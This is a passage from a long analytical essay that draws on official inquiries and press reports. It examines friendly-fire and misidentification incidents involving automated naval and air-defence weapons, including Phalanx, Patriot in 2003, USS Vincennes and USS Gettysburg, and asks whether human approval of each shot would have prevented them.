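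If the afternoon version is correct, each of the three ships acted sensibly. One passed on a warning, one launched a decoy, and one had its gun ready. The combination of these actions caused the accident, and nobody on Jarrett had to approve the burst before the gun fired.

In an accident five years later, an operator did have to approve firing. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri was practising with her Phalanx guns west of Hawaii during a multinational exercise when one of them shot down an American A-6E attack aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected, and a boat from Yuugiri picked them up with minor injuries. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that officials first blamed a mechanical failure in the gun and later found human error. According to Naval Gazing, the radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of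 the target, and the operator ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft was out of range.

How bad that error was depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, but a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. The Aviation Safety Network's user-written entry, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173* (2009), gives 5.5 to 6 kilometres. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, or 175 metres per second, a gap of 2.5 miles would have given the operator about 23 seconds between the aircraft and the target. A gap of 100 metres would have given just over half a second, which no sensible navy would accept when planning a live shoot. The longer distances are therefore more believable, and the operator seems to have had plenty of time to wait but trusted the radar lock and fired too soon.

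The Yuugiri accident is therefore evidence against the idea that per-shot approval would have prevented accidents like Jarrett's. The operator had authority over the shot and the weather was good, but there was no check on what the radar had locked on to. Later guns have cameras aligned with the barrels, so an operator can look at the target before firing.

Accounts of Phalanx often include a third and worse accident, in which rounds from USS El Paso reportedly hit USS Iwo Jima during an exercise in October 1989 and killed an officer. Naval Gazing's history of the gun covers the other two accidents but does not mention this one. Without an inquiry report that establishes the gun's setting and the cause, we cannot know whether automatic fire was to blame.

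### When nobody switched it on

The attack on USS Stark has a much better source, the report of the formal investigation led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp. On 17 May 1987, during the Iran–Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate in the Persian Gulf, apparently by mistake. The report, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in redacted form after a freedom of information request, records where the people in the ship's combat information centre were almost minute by minute.

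Sharp found that Phalanx was in stand-by "during the entire attack". Its operator had gone to the toilet at about 8:50 p.m. without telling the tactical action officer, who was in charge of the watch. At 9:04 a senior technician sent someone to fetch him. Nobody noticed when the jet turned towards the ship a minute later. The jet fired its first missile at 9:07 and its second at 9:08. The first hit at 9:09, while the operator's seat was still empty. Stark did not fire any weapons, either manually or automatically.

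The captain, Glenn Brindel, had given a different account in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, and that there had been no time to switch. Officials were puzzled that the gun had not sounded an alarm, as it should have in manual. Sharp's finding that it was in stand-by would explain the lack of an alarm, although the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an analysis in a professional journal, claims that Phalanx searches for targets even in stand-by.

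The problem was that nobody in the combat information centre knew a missile was coming, more than a lack of time. The first missile came from 22.5 nautical miles (42 kilometres) away and took around two minutes to arrive, while a powered gun needed five seconds. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at 9:07, but the crew first took it for something on the surface. When he later called out an inbound missile, the warning did not reach the tactical action officer. A gun already in automatic would not have depended on any of them recognising the threat.

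The gun might still have failed. One of its self-tests had been failing intermittently because a wire was wrongly connected. The captain knew but did not file a formal fault report, partly because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would work in an emergency mode. The crew had not fired it since 22 March and had let a routine calibration lapse, because they mistakenly believed that they could fire it only in approved gunnery areas. The missiles also came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, which was close to the edge of the gun's arc according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and the ship never turned. The Institute nevertheless found no evidence that the gun was out of order.

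Brindel had a serious reason for avoiding automatic mode. Iraqi aircraft flew over American warships daily, and Iraq was close to being an ally. In the previous nine months, its air force had flown some 330 anti-ship missions without hitting an American warship. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) argued that Brindel would have been derelict to choose automatic. If one friendly or neutral aircraft flew over the ship each day, and an automatic gun wrongly shot down one in 300, it would shoot down about one every ten months. The one-in-300 rate is invented, but a captain in 1987 had no measured rate to use.

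That argument only covers leaving the gun in automatic all the time. The U.S. Naval Institute thinks the tactical action officer should have switched it on when the jet turned towards the ship. It describes a similar approach to USS Coontz three days earlier, when Coontz radioed the pilot, turned side-on so that her weapons could bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed her chaff. That jet never turned towards her. The Sharp inquiry concluded, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, that Stark's combat system, "if properly employed", could have defended her without her taking the first hit. Brindel replied, in a letter covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, that his watch had deficiencies but the main causes were radars and electronics that did not perform as advertised.

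Switching modes at the right moment requires an attentive watch team. On Stark, the lapse that left the gun in stand-by also meant that nobody was ready to change it. A standing order to use automatic protects a ship even when its crew is inattentive, but it exposes passing aircraft to the gun for as long as the order is in force.

One sentence in the U.S. Navy's copy of the inquiry records that the Navy changed the rules of engagement after the attack. The censor removed nearly all the opinions and recommendations, so the document does not show whether the Navy gave new orders about Phalanx. Events in 1991 suggest that it let the use of automatic mode depend on circumstances. The War Zone reports that Missouri kept her four guns in stand-by until the Iraqi missile attack and then switched them to automatic, while Jarrett's gun was already in automatic when it fired at the chaff.

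### Combat since 2024

By Naval Gazing's count, Phalanx first shot down a hostile missile in early 2024, after more than four decades in service. The destroyer USS Gravely used it against a cruise missile in the Red Sea, off Yemen. The only available detail is that the intercept happened "within a mile" of the ship. The case is good evidence that Phalanx can work in combat, but not that automatic mode was necessary, because the gun's setting is not public.

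Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026) describes how USS Thomas Hudner used a missile to destroy an attack drone less than a mile away in June 2025. The crew then found a second drone behind it, already too close for missiles. The ship's combat management system selected the 5-inch deck gun, which hit the drone with its third shot, a few hundred feet from the ship. The drone was well within Phalanx's range, and the article does not explain why the ship used the larger gun. The drone may have been outside the Phalanx gun's arc, or too slow to qualify as a missile.

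### The same gun above a military base

In 2004 the US Army's chief of staff, General Peter Schoomaker, asked for a better defence against the rockets and mortar bombs that were hitting American bases in Iraq. Phalanx's manufacturer, Raytheon, put the gun on a trailer with a generator, and the Army connected it to the radars it already used to locate enemy artillery. The first two C-RAM systems reached Iraq in May 2005, and Naval Gazing reports at least 40 there at the height of the American presence. Naval Gazing calls them quite effective, and NavWeaps mentions reports of successful intercepts, but neither gives the numbers of rounds stopped and missed that would be needed to calculate a success rate.

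The naval Phalanx fires solid metal darts, which fall into the water if they miss. On land they would fall on the base or on people living around it, so C-RAM fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. This protects people on the ground much better than it protects aircraft, because a round has to stay live until it reaches its target and can still hit a helicopter in its path.

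NavWeaps lists one type of round with an effective range of 2,000 metres against mortar bombs and a flight time of 3.69 seconds to that distance. A helicopter at 70 metres per second moves about 260 metres in that time. Before a burst, a person or program therefore has to know both whether the line of fire is empty and whether anything will fly into it over the next four seconds.

A soldier has more time to make this check than a ship's crew has against a fast missile. Ignoring air resistance, a mortar bomb fired at 45 degrees that lands four kilometres away is in the air for about 29 seconds. The radar needs some of that time to detect the bomb and predict its path, and several bombs may arrive together, but a soldier could plausibly answer a yes-or-no question about the airspace. The question also differs from the one on a ship, because almost anything falling steeply towards a base is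 a shell or a rocket, so the target is rarely in doubt, but friendly aircraft may be taking off and landing all day.

How far C-RAM counts as a precedent for automatic fire depends heavily on whether the Army requires such a check, and from whom. According to NavWeaps, the system sets off strobe lights to warn people nearby and "authorizes" the gun to open fire. "Authorizes" could refer to a computer's signal or to the last step of a procedure that involves a soldier. Even if the gun can run the whole sequence alone, its unit's orders may require it to wait for a person every time.

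### Why so few people have objected

Phalanx has caused much less controversy than its degree of automation would suggest. Its range is only about a mile, it fires at objects that appear to be about to hit the ship, and the people it endangers by mistake mostly belong to the same navy or an ally. After Yuugiri shot down the A-6E, a US Pacific Fleet spokesman said "accidents happen", and President Clinton formally accepted a Japanese apology. The incident would have been much harder to settle this way if it had killed two civilians from a neutral country.

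The short effective range is only a partial safeguard, because the rounds travel well beyond it. According to NavWeaps, they reach 5.5 kilometres when fired upward at 45 degrees, nearly four times the effective range, which makes the danger area more than 13 times as large. Missouri was within or close to that distance from Jarrett, and most of the rounds that hit her had lost too much energy to do more than dent the metal. The gun is intended for a narrow class of targets, but it identifies them by movement, and a low-flying jet can move like a missile.

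The small number of known accidents is also weak evidence of a low accident rate, because nobody has published how much of the time crews keep the guns in automatic mode. By 2007, 22 navies had about 900 Phalanx guns, but crews like Stark's deliberately kept the gun out of automatic mode when friendly aircraft were nearby. If all 900 guns were in automatic mode for a whole year, they would accumulate 900 gun-years in that mode. If crews used it only 1% of the time, the total would be nine gun-years, and the same number of accidents would imply a rate a hundred times higher.

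The limits that made the gun acceptable may not apply when its control system is used with another weapon. SeaRAM, a later system, combines the Phalanx radar and control system with a launcher for 11 missiles that outrange the gun. Naval Gazing describes it as capable of autonomous self-defence and reports that the Navy has fitted it to several destroyers to protect them while their main radars are being used against ballistic missiles.

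## What the inquiries found about the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft.

According to the Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2005), Patriot's job in the 2003 war was to stop tactical ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. A friendly aircraft was therefore in danger only if a battery's computer reported one of those two kinds of missile where the aircraft was. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and it reported a ballistic missile where there was only the F/A-18.

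The public evidence about the two shootdowns is uneven. The British government published a six-page summary of a full board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. U.S. Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, released only a short summary on the F/A-18, and the Army's own board report is classified. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) quotes a few phrases from the Army board, whose documents Hawley's team read for a study that the Army requested in 2004. Much of what outsiders know about the F/A-18 shootdown comes from Hawley and from a Texas television reporter with unnamed sources.

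### A Tornado that fitted the description of a missile

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London), it had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (5.5 kilometres). A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile flying straight at them. An IFF query brought no reply. The track met all the criteria for that kind of missile, so the crew fired in self-defence. Both airmen died instantly.

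This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the work of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The board worked alongside the American investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses from both countries. The board listed eight contributory factors without ranking them.

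The first problem was the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The board argued that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. A missile diving on a radar and an aircraft descending towards an airfield can both come closer while losing height, so broad criteria can match both. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the criteria accepted anything that descended towards the battery at between 200 and 1,200 metres per second without answering an IFF query. A Tornado that was flying at 220 metres per second and did not answer would qualify. If all of Iraq's missiles flew at 600 or more, raising the lower limit to 500 would exclude the Tornado and still include every Iraqi missile.

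The Tornado did not identify itself because its transponder had a fault. The encrypted mode, Mode 4, had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the equipment off. The most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The air forces had procedures for aircraft with failed transponders, but the crew could use them only if they knew about the failure.

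The battery could send Mode 4 IFF queries, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. If a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole transponder, though, it presumably would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The crew also had little information about the surrounding airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. The Ministry of Defence uses "autonomous" to describe a battery operating without a direct link to its headquarters, which is unrelated to automatic mode.

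The board found that Patriot crews had learned to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to the threats Iraq posed or to false alarms. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

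Waiting would have been a bad choice against a real missile, which could have destroyed the radar and killed the crew. If p is the chance that the missile is real, firing makes sense when p × (the loss from wrongly waiting) exceeds (1 − p) × (the loss from wrongly firing). If the two losses are about equal, the crew should fire only when the missile is probably real. The crew had no figure for p, and training people to trust the system in effect sets it close to 1.

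The rules of engagement did not correct for this. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the aircraft "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The Tornado's crew had also followed their instructions. They were flying at the published speed and height for returning to base, but the people who wrote those procedures had not accounted for where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles pointed.

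Central Command's investigators found no negligence by the battery's crew, and its officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board's broader explanation is more convincing, because the transponder fault explains why the aircraft did not reply, but not why the lack of a reply and an ordinary descent were enough to make it a target.

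The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley says less than 10 seconds, while the board says one minute. Hawley mentions his figure in passing to illustrate how little time ballistic missiles allow, but the computer had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile. The board had witness statements and recorded data, so its figure is probably more accurate, unless the two figures measure different parts of the engagement. In a minute, a crew could at least have tried to radio the neighbouring battery.

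### The F-16 that fired first

Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, says that two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. The U.S. Army (2004) reported only that the F-16 fired on the battery and that nobody was hurt. The Defense Science Board added that the attackers mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. None of these accounts explains why the radar locked on.

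The pilot was in much the same position as the battery crew two days earlier, although no automatic weapon fired in this case. A radar lock can mean that a missile will follow, so the pilot had an instrument reading that indicated a threat, little time and a right to self-defence. A system that often treats friendly aircraft as targets can therefore cause fratricide without launching anything, by making friendly pilots afraid of it. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. One of those pilots, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White, named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last email home, according to UPI (2003).

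### How a precaution fired at the F/A-18

White was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in the early hours of 2 April when a Patriot missile hit his F/A-18 near Karbala, in central Iraq.

By then commanders were keeping the launchers on standby as a precaution, while the batteries stayed in automatic mode. The weakness of this arrangement appears when the conditions change one at a time:

| Moment | Mode | Qualifying track | Launcher | Result |
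|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watch | Automatic | No | Standby | Nothing happens |
| A false track appears | Automatic | Yes | Standby | Only the launcher prevents a shot |
| Someone readies the launcher | Automatic | Yes | Ready | The battery fires |

Once a track qualified for automatic engagement, a launcher would fire as soon as it was made ready. In Hawley's account, the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" to prepare for an engagement. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure, and the first available launcher fired.

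The director gave this order because several crews had made the same mistake. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence, based on Central Command's summary. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the fighting, also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident".

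Their confidence would have been reasonable if the two radars' errors had been independent. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic tracks, so one cause could mislead both. A second report is much weaker evidence when the radars are likely to share a fault. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 that a single missile track is false, and that a fault on one radar has a 1 in 50 chance of also appearing on the next. A second report then changes the odds to 5 to 2 in favour of a real missile. If the same interference always affects both radars, the odds remain 20 to 1 against.

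The starting odds are plausible. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for a Dallas television station, said that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war, and the Defense Science Board counted nine real missiles that threatened the areas Patriot was defending. Crews could easily dismiss some of the false tracks, but according to Riggs's sources, this track looked unusually credible, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery.

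According to Central Command's summary, the operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes instead that electromagnetic interference between radars produced the track, and that there was no missile. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker near the target and destroys it by collision. Its seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18. If Hawley is right, even a perfect transponder might not have saved White, because the track the crew saw did not represent his aircraft.

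Riggs had reported from inside the battalion before the invasion and had seen false missile tracks on its screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Burnham's *Friendly fire incidents will be investigated* records that three days after White's death, the coalition's air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, said that every measure had been taken to avoid such incidents. Moseley may have believed this, but an internal Army briefing that Riggs quotes shows that a Patriot battery in Jordan had also had false tracks before the war, and that nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

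Riggs's sources also describe two occasions when crews in the same battalion did not fire. While White's flight leader was still in the air, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the leader's aircraft change on its screen from an unknown to a ballistic missile. The battery had orders to launch, but it was further from the apparent threat and its officers took the time to check the flight data. At the battery that had fired, the missiles launched before anyone could open the display that showed whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. The next day, that battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its crew had lost contact with battalion headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but no longer trusted the system and held fire.

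These two accounts rest on unnamed sources, and nobody can check them against recordings because the battalion's data recorders were broken. Riggs's article is also inconsistent about whether the Tornado appeared on radar as a ballistic missile or a cruise missile. Still, the behaviour he describes is plausible, and it is the best public evidence that soldiers with the same equipment and much the same training could catch the error if they had time or a reason to doubt.

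The inquiries disagreed about blame. The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later decided that no discipline was warranted, according to The Washington Post. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details. The crew that shot down the Tornado, however, had followed the rules.

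### Which mode the batteries were in

The Patriot crew probably approved the shot that hit the Tornado, although popular accounts often treat both shootdowns as cases of a machine firing by itself. The Ministry of Defence writes that the crew had a minute to decide and launched the missile, and that a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues also report that people approved shots in some of the 2003 incidents.

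Some doubt remains about whether a soldier approved the shot at the Tornado. Hawley writes that the standby order allowed batteries to "remain" in automatic mode after the Tornado was shot down, which implies that they were already in it. He also dates the danger from the moment the Army first switched the system to automatic. The Defense Science Board calls the wartime operating protocol "largely automatic" without separating the two cases. But when Hawley describes the F/A-18 shootdown, he specifies automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the system had not classified the Tornado as one. If the automatic setting covered only ballistic missiles, a soldier still had to approve this shot, which would reconcile the accounts. No public document confirms that this battery had those settings.

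For the F/A-18, the better evidence points to an automatic launch. Hawley had read the boards' documents, and Riggs's sources had given much the same account years before Hawley's was published: an officer ordered a battery to bring its launchers up, and this set off "an automated launch of two missiles". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* says an operator fired them, but this short entry also assigns Patriot to the Navy, so it deserves little weight. Central Command's summary is a more serious objection. As The Washington Post reported it, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary may describe an order that caused a launch as an order to launch, or the tactical director may really have ordered one. The first is more likely because it explains why Hawley's account dwells on an order that nobody intended as a command to fire.

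The missiles that killed White launched because the tactical director gave an order, but the director probably did not mean to fire, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did. A log that recorded only human inputs could show a person in the loop for both aircraft without showing this difference.

### Four explanations

The two shootdowns had little in common technically, so a reform that would have prevented one might not have prevented the other. The judgements below about the Tornado follow the British board's where it made any, but those about the F/A-18 are more speculative.

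| Change | Effect on the Tornado | Effect on the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Probably saved | None |
| A working transponder | Saved | Doubtful, if the track was false |
| A full data link to headquarters | More likely recognised as friendly | None, as headquarters shared the error |
| Human approval for each shot | Little, as the crew probably approved it | Possibly saved |
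| More time spent checking the track | Probably saved | Possibly saved |

Only extra checking had a good chance of helping in both cases, and Patriot crews had learned to do the opposite.

Hawley sees this training as the last in a long series of problems. Designers automated what they could and left the operators to "take care of" whatever remained, without establishing what that was or whether people could do it. Operational tests showed that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, crews came to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The Army also routinely put inexperienced soldiers, trained largely by rote, in the key positions. Hawley thinks that by 2003 operators were bound to rely too heavily on the automation, and he places little of the blame on them.

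Operators' attitudes best explain the Tornado case, in which a crew accepted a label that might have been corrected if they had waited a minute. Concern about those attitudes was also why Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air defence commander, had asked for Hawley's help. Vane wanted to know how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", a problem that psychologists had studied for decades. But attitudes cannot explain where a false track came from. They also do not easily explain why one battery checked the data and did not fire on White's flight leader, unless that crew acted differently because it was farther from the threat.

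The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents puts less weight on individual mistakes. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before people can step in. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well. Radars interfered with one another, false reports appeared to confirm each other, a safety precaution triggered the launch, and the seeker, with no missile to find, picked up an aircraft instead. Even Hawley calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense.

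Ding accepts that the false tracks were relatively unpredictable and that Perrow's theory suits this case best. This is hard to accept in full because, according to the Army's own briefing, units in Jordan and Kuwait had seen false tracks before the war. It was harder to foresee how the tracks would combine with the standby order, but commanders had invented that order only days earlier, and someone could have tested it with a simulated track. The theory fits the Tornado shootdown even less well, because transponder failures are common and operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

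The Defense Science Board described the shootdowns as the result of a series of defences that all failed. The Mode 4 identification system performed very poorly, the communication links and shared air picture that everyone assumed were in place did not exist, and the operating protocol suited a heavy missile attack better than a sky full of friendly aircraft. To illustrate with invented rates, if a transponder failed to answer one time in 100, one silent aircraft in 1,000 flew like a missile, and crews missed one in ten of these errors, there would be one shootdown per million observations. The Board thought that Patriot batteries might have had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft, so even defences this good would allow a few shootdowns.

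Multiplying the rates is valid only if the defences fail independently, and they did not. The Tornado's lack of an identification reply helped to create the false label and also removed the evidence that could have exposed it. More links between units do not always prevent such errors. The battery that shot down the Tornado knew too little because it was cut off, but the batteries near Karbala passed a mistake to one another and became more certain of it. The Board's account covers what needed repair well, but it does not explain why nobody had repaired it. The Board itself was "puzzled" that the faults in Mode 4 had never been properly fixed, although they had shown up in many exercises.

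Ding, a political scientist, blames the way the Pentagon buys software, the same fixed "waterfall" sequence that Hawley criticises. He argues that confusing displays survive because users see them too late, that designers do not learn how crews will use the system, and that known faults remain because they have become too expensive to fix. His clearest example is an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran let a Scud through to a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 soldiers. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to leave the computer on for so long.

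This explains much better than the other theories why Patriot went to war with known faults. In 2003 its criteria for identifying missiles covered weapons from all over the world because, according to Ding, the developers had too little contact with the soldiers who would face a particular enemy. Money also mattered. The Pentagon had spent $3 billion since 1991 on improving Patriot against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). But procurement had little to do with the communications equipment still in transit, the missing Mode 1 codes or the order to keep the launchers on standby.

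Ding also doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information. This goes too far, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, and officers elsewhere in the battalion that shot down White used a little extra time to avoid killing another pilot. His evidence that a different method of buying software would be safer is limited to one successful case, a flight-planning tool that the Air Force used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and he acknowledges that a failure there would have had different consequences.

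The explanations overlap more than their advocates suggest. Ding relies heavily on Hawley, who also blames procurement, and Hawley borrows from Perrow. Ding and Hawley disagree mainly about where to spend effort. If Ding is right, better training cannot compensate for a badly designed system. Hawley would change the design too, but he thinks crews would still need far more expertise than the Army gave them.

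### The warning of 1992

Hawley had already made most of his argument in 1992, in a review of research on automation called "The Human Side of Automation". By his account, he gave a copy after the shootdowns to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later, one of the inquiry's chief technical specialists asked Hawley whether he had really written it in 1992, and said that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

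The story deserves some caution because Hawley is the only source for the conversation, he did not publish the 1992 version, and the report he and two colleagues issued under the same title appeared in 2005, after the events. "Everything" is also too strong if it includes radar interference or the effect of putting launchers on standby, which were unlikely to be predicted in a review of research on human behaviour. Hawley himself makes the more modest claim that specialists like him are very good at predicting the kinds of error an automated system will produce, but very poor at predicting their timing and number.

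Even this modest version is damaging to the Army, which could have trained operators to question the computer without knowing when a failure would happen. Hawley says that after 1991 it instead reduced both the experience of its crews and the length of their training. But an organisation can easily ignore a warning that does not say how often failures will happen. Commanders in the 1990s could weigh the paper against a war in which, as far as they knew, the automatic mode had worked and had not shot down any friendly aircraft.

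### What changed and what did not

After White's death, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' standing authority to fire, under which both shootdowns had occurred. Hawley reports that Patriot did not launch again during the war and that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. The restriction was therefore never tested where it mattered most, on whether the Air Force could authorise a shot in time against a real missile.

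Requiring an Air Force controller to approve each shot might not have prevented both shootdowns. A controller with a view of the whole airspace could well have recognised the Tornado. But a controller receiving the same false reports from two batteries near Karbala might have approved the shot at the F/A-18, unless someone at that level had known that the radars could mislead each other.

To address the faults the British board had found, the commander who reviewed its work recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence wrote in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations. The U.S. Army gave battalion command posts satellite radios and revised Patriot's software and procedures. The Defense Science Board also wanted repairs to Mode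 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft and a protocol that gave operators more control over major actions.

The most ambitious American reform was a new command post that Hawley compares to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The Army had accepted that two people in a van should no longer run an engagement. It planned to move the firing decision to a larger team with a better picture of the airspace, provided the team could decide quickly enough.

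The Army tested the idea in 2006 together with a major software update intended to fix the faults of 2003. Hawley's team watched the soldiers prepare and saw the old training habits return. The unit completed its scheduled events, but individuals and crews did not reach the standard those events were supposed to produce. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that operating the new software required more than the Army's training standard provided. According to Hawley, the request to release the software to units mostly did not address these problems.

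## What inquiries found when people made the decision to fire

People have also decided to fire at the wrong aircraft, so making a person approve every shot, the obvious remedy after the shootdowns of 2003, would not prevent every such mistake. In 1988 the captain of the American cruiser USS Vincennes authorised the missiles that destroyed an Iranian airliner, and in December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg decided to fire at two American fighters. Less is public about two other cases, in which the German frigate Hessen fired at an American drone in 2024 and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es in 2026.

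### An airliner that Aegis tracked correctly

On the morning of 3 July 1988, Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off for Dubai. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew of Vincennes decided early on that the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They radioed several warnings and got no answer. When the aircraft was about ten nautical miles (19 kilometres) away, the captain, Will Rogers, authorised two missiles. They brought down the airliner about seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board.

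The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded Aegis data did not match the crew's testimony. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily through about 12,000 feet (3.7 kilometres) at an ordinary speed for an airliner, but sailors in the combat information centre had called out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship.

The crew had also misidentified the airliner. Its transponder replied on the mode that civil aircraft use, but a sailor reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14s. He had most likely left the IFF equipment set to accept replies from the area around Bandar Abbas after the airliner had moved on, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. It is less clear why people thought the airliner was descending. Aegis had given its track a new number and reused the old one for an American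 aircraft far away. One later theory is that someone typed in the old number and read the American aircraft's altitude instead.

Fogarty attributed much of the error to stress, concluding that the crew may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. They had reason to expect one, since they were in a gun battle and an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark fourteen months earlier. Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

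Other critics blamed the displays. The large screens that Rogers watched did not show altitude. It appeared as a number on smaller readouts, which did not show whether it was rising or falling. A sailor who read 11,000 feet could tell that the aircraft was climbing only by remembering that it had been at 9,000 feet shortly before, which is hard to do in the middle of a battle.

A third group blamed Rogers's command. David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and later publicly criticised Vincennes as too aggressive. His judgement is strong evidence that an officer with access to similar data could judge the aircraft correctly. But Sides was not in a gun battle, so stress could also explain the difference between the ships.

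The Navy concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. Ding's *Machine Failing* objects to such conclusions, about both Vincennes and Patriot, because they count software as failing only if it does not meet its written requirements. The altitude readout supports his view. The number was correct, but the designers had presented it in a form that a crew under pressure could easily get wrong.

Unlike in the Patriot cases, the computer aboard the Vincennes had correct information. Automatic fire would have spared the airliner only if the firing rule had relied on radar measurements and not on the crew's judgments. A doctrine statement that allowed fire only at descending tracks would have worked, since Aegis never recorded a descent. But if the statement had relied on identity, and a sailor had marked the track as hostile, the computer would have acted on the sailor's mistake.

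### Two shots from USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air and missile defence for the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts. On the night of 21 December 2024, Truman's aircraft attacked the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation the Navy published a year later, reports that the change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. As the aircraft returned, observers on the cruiser came to believe they had all landed.

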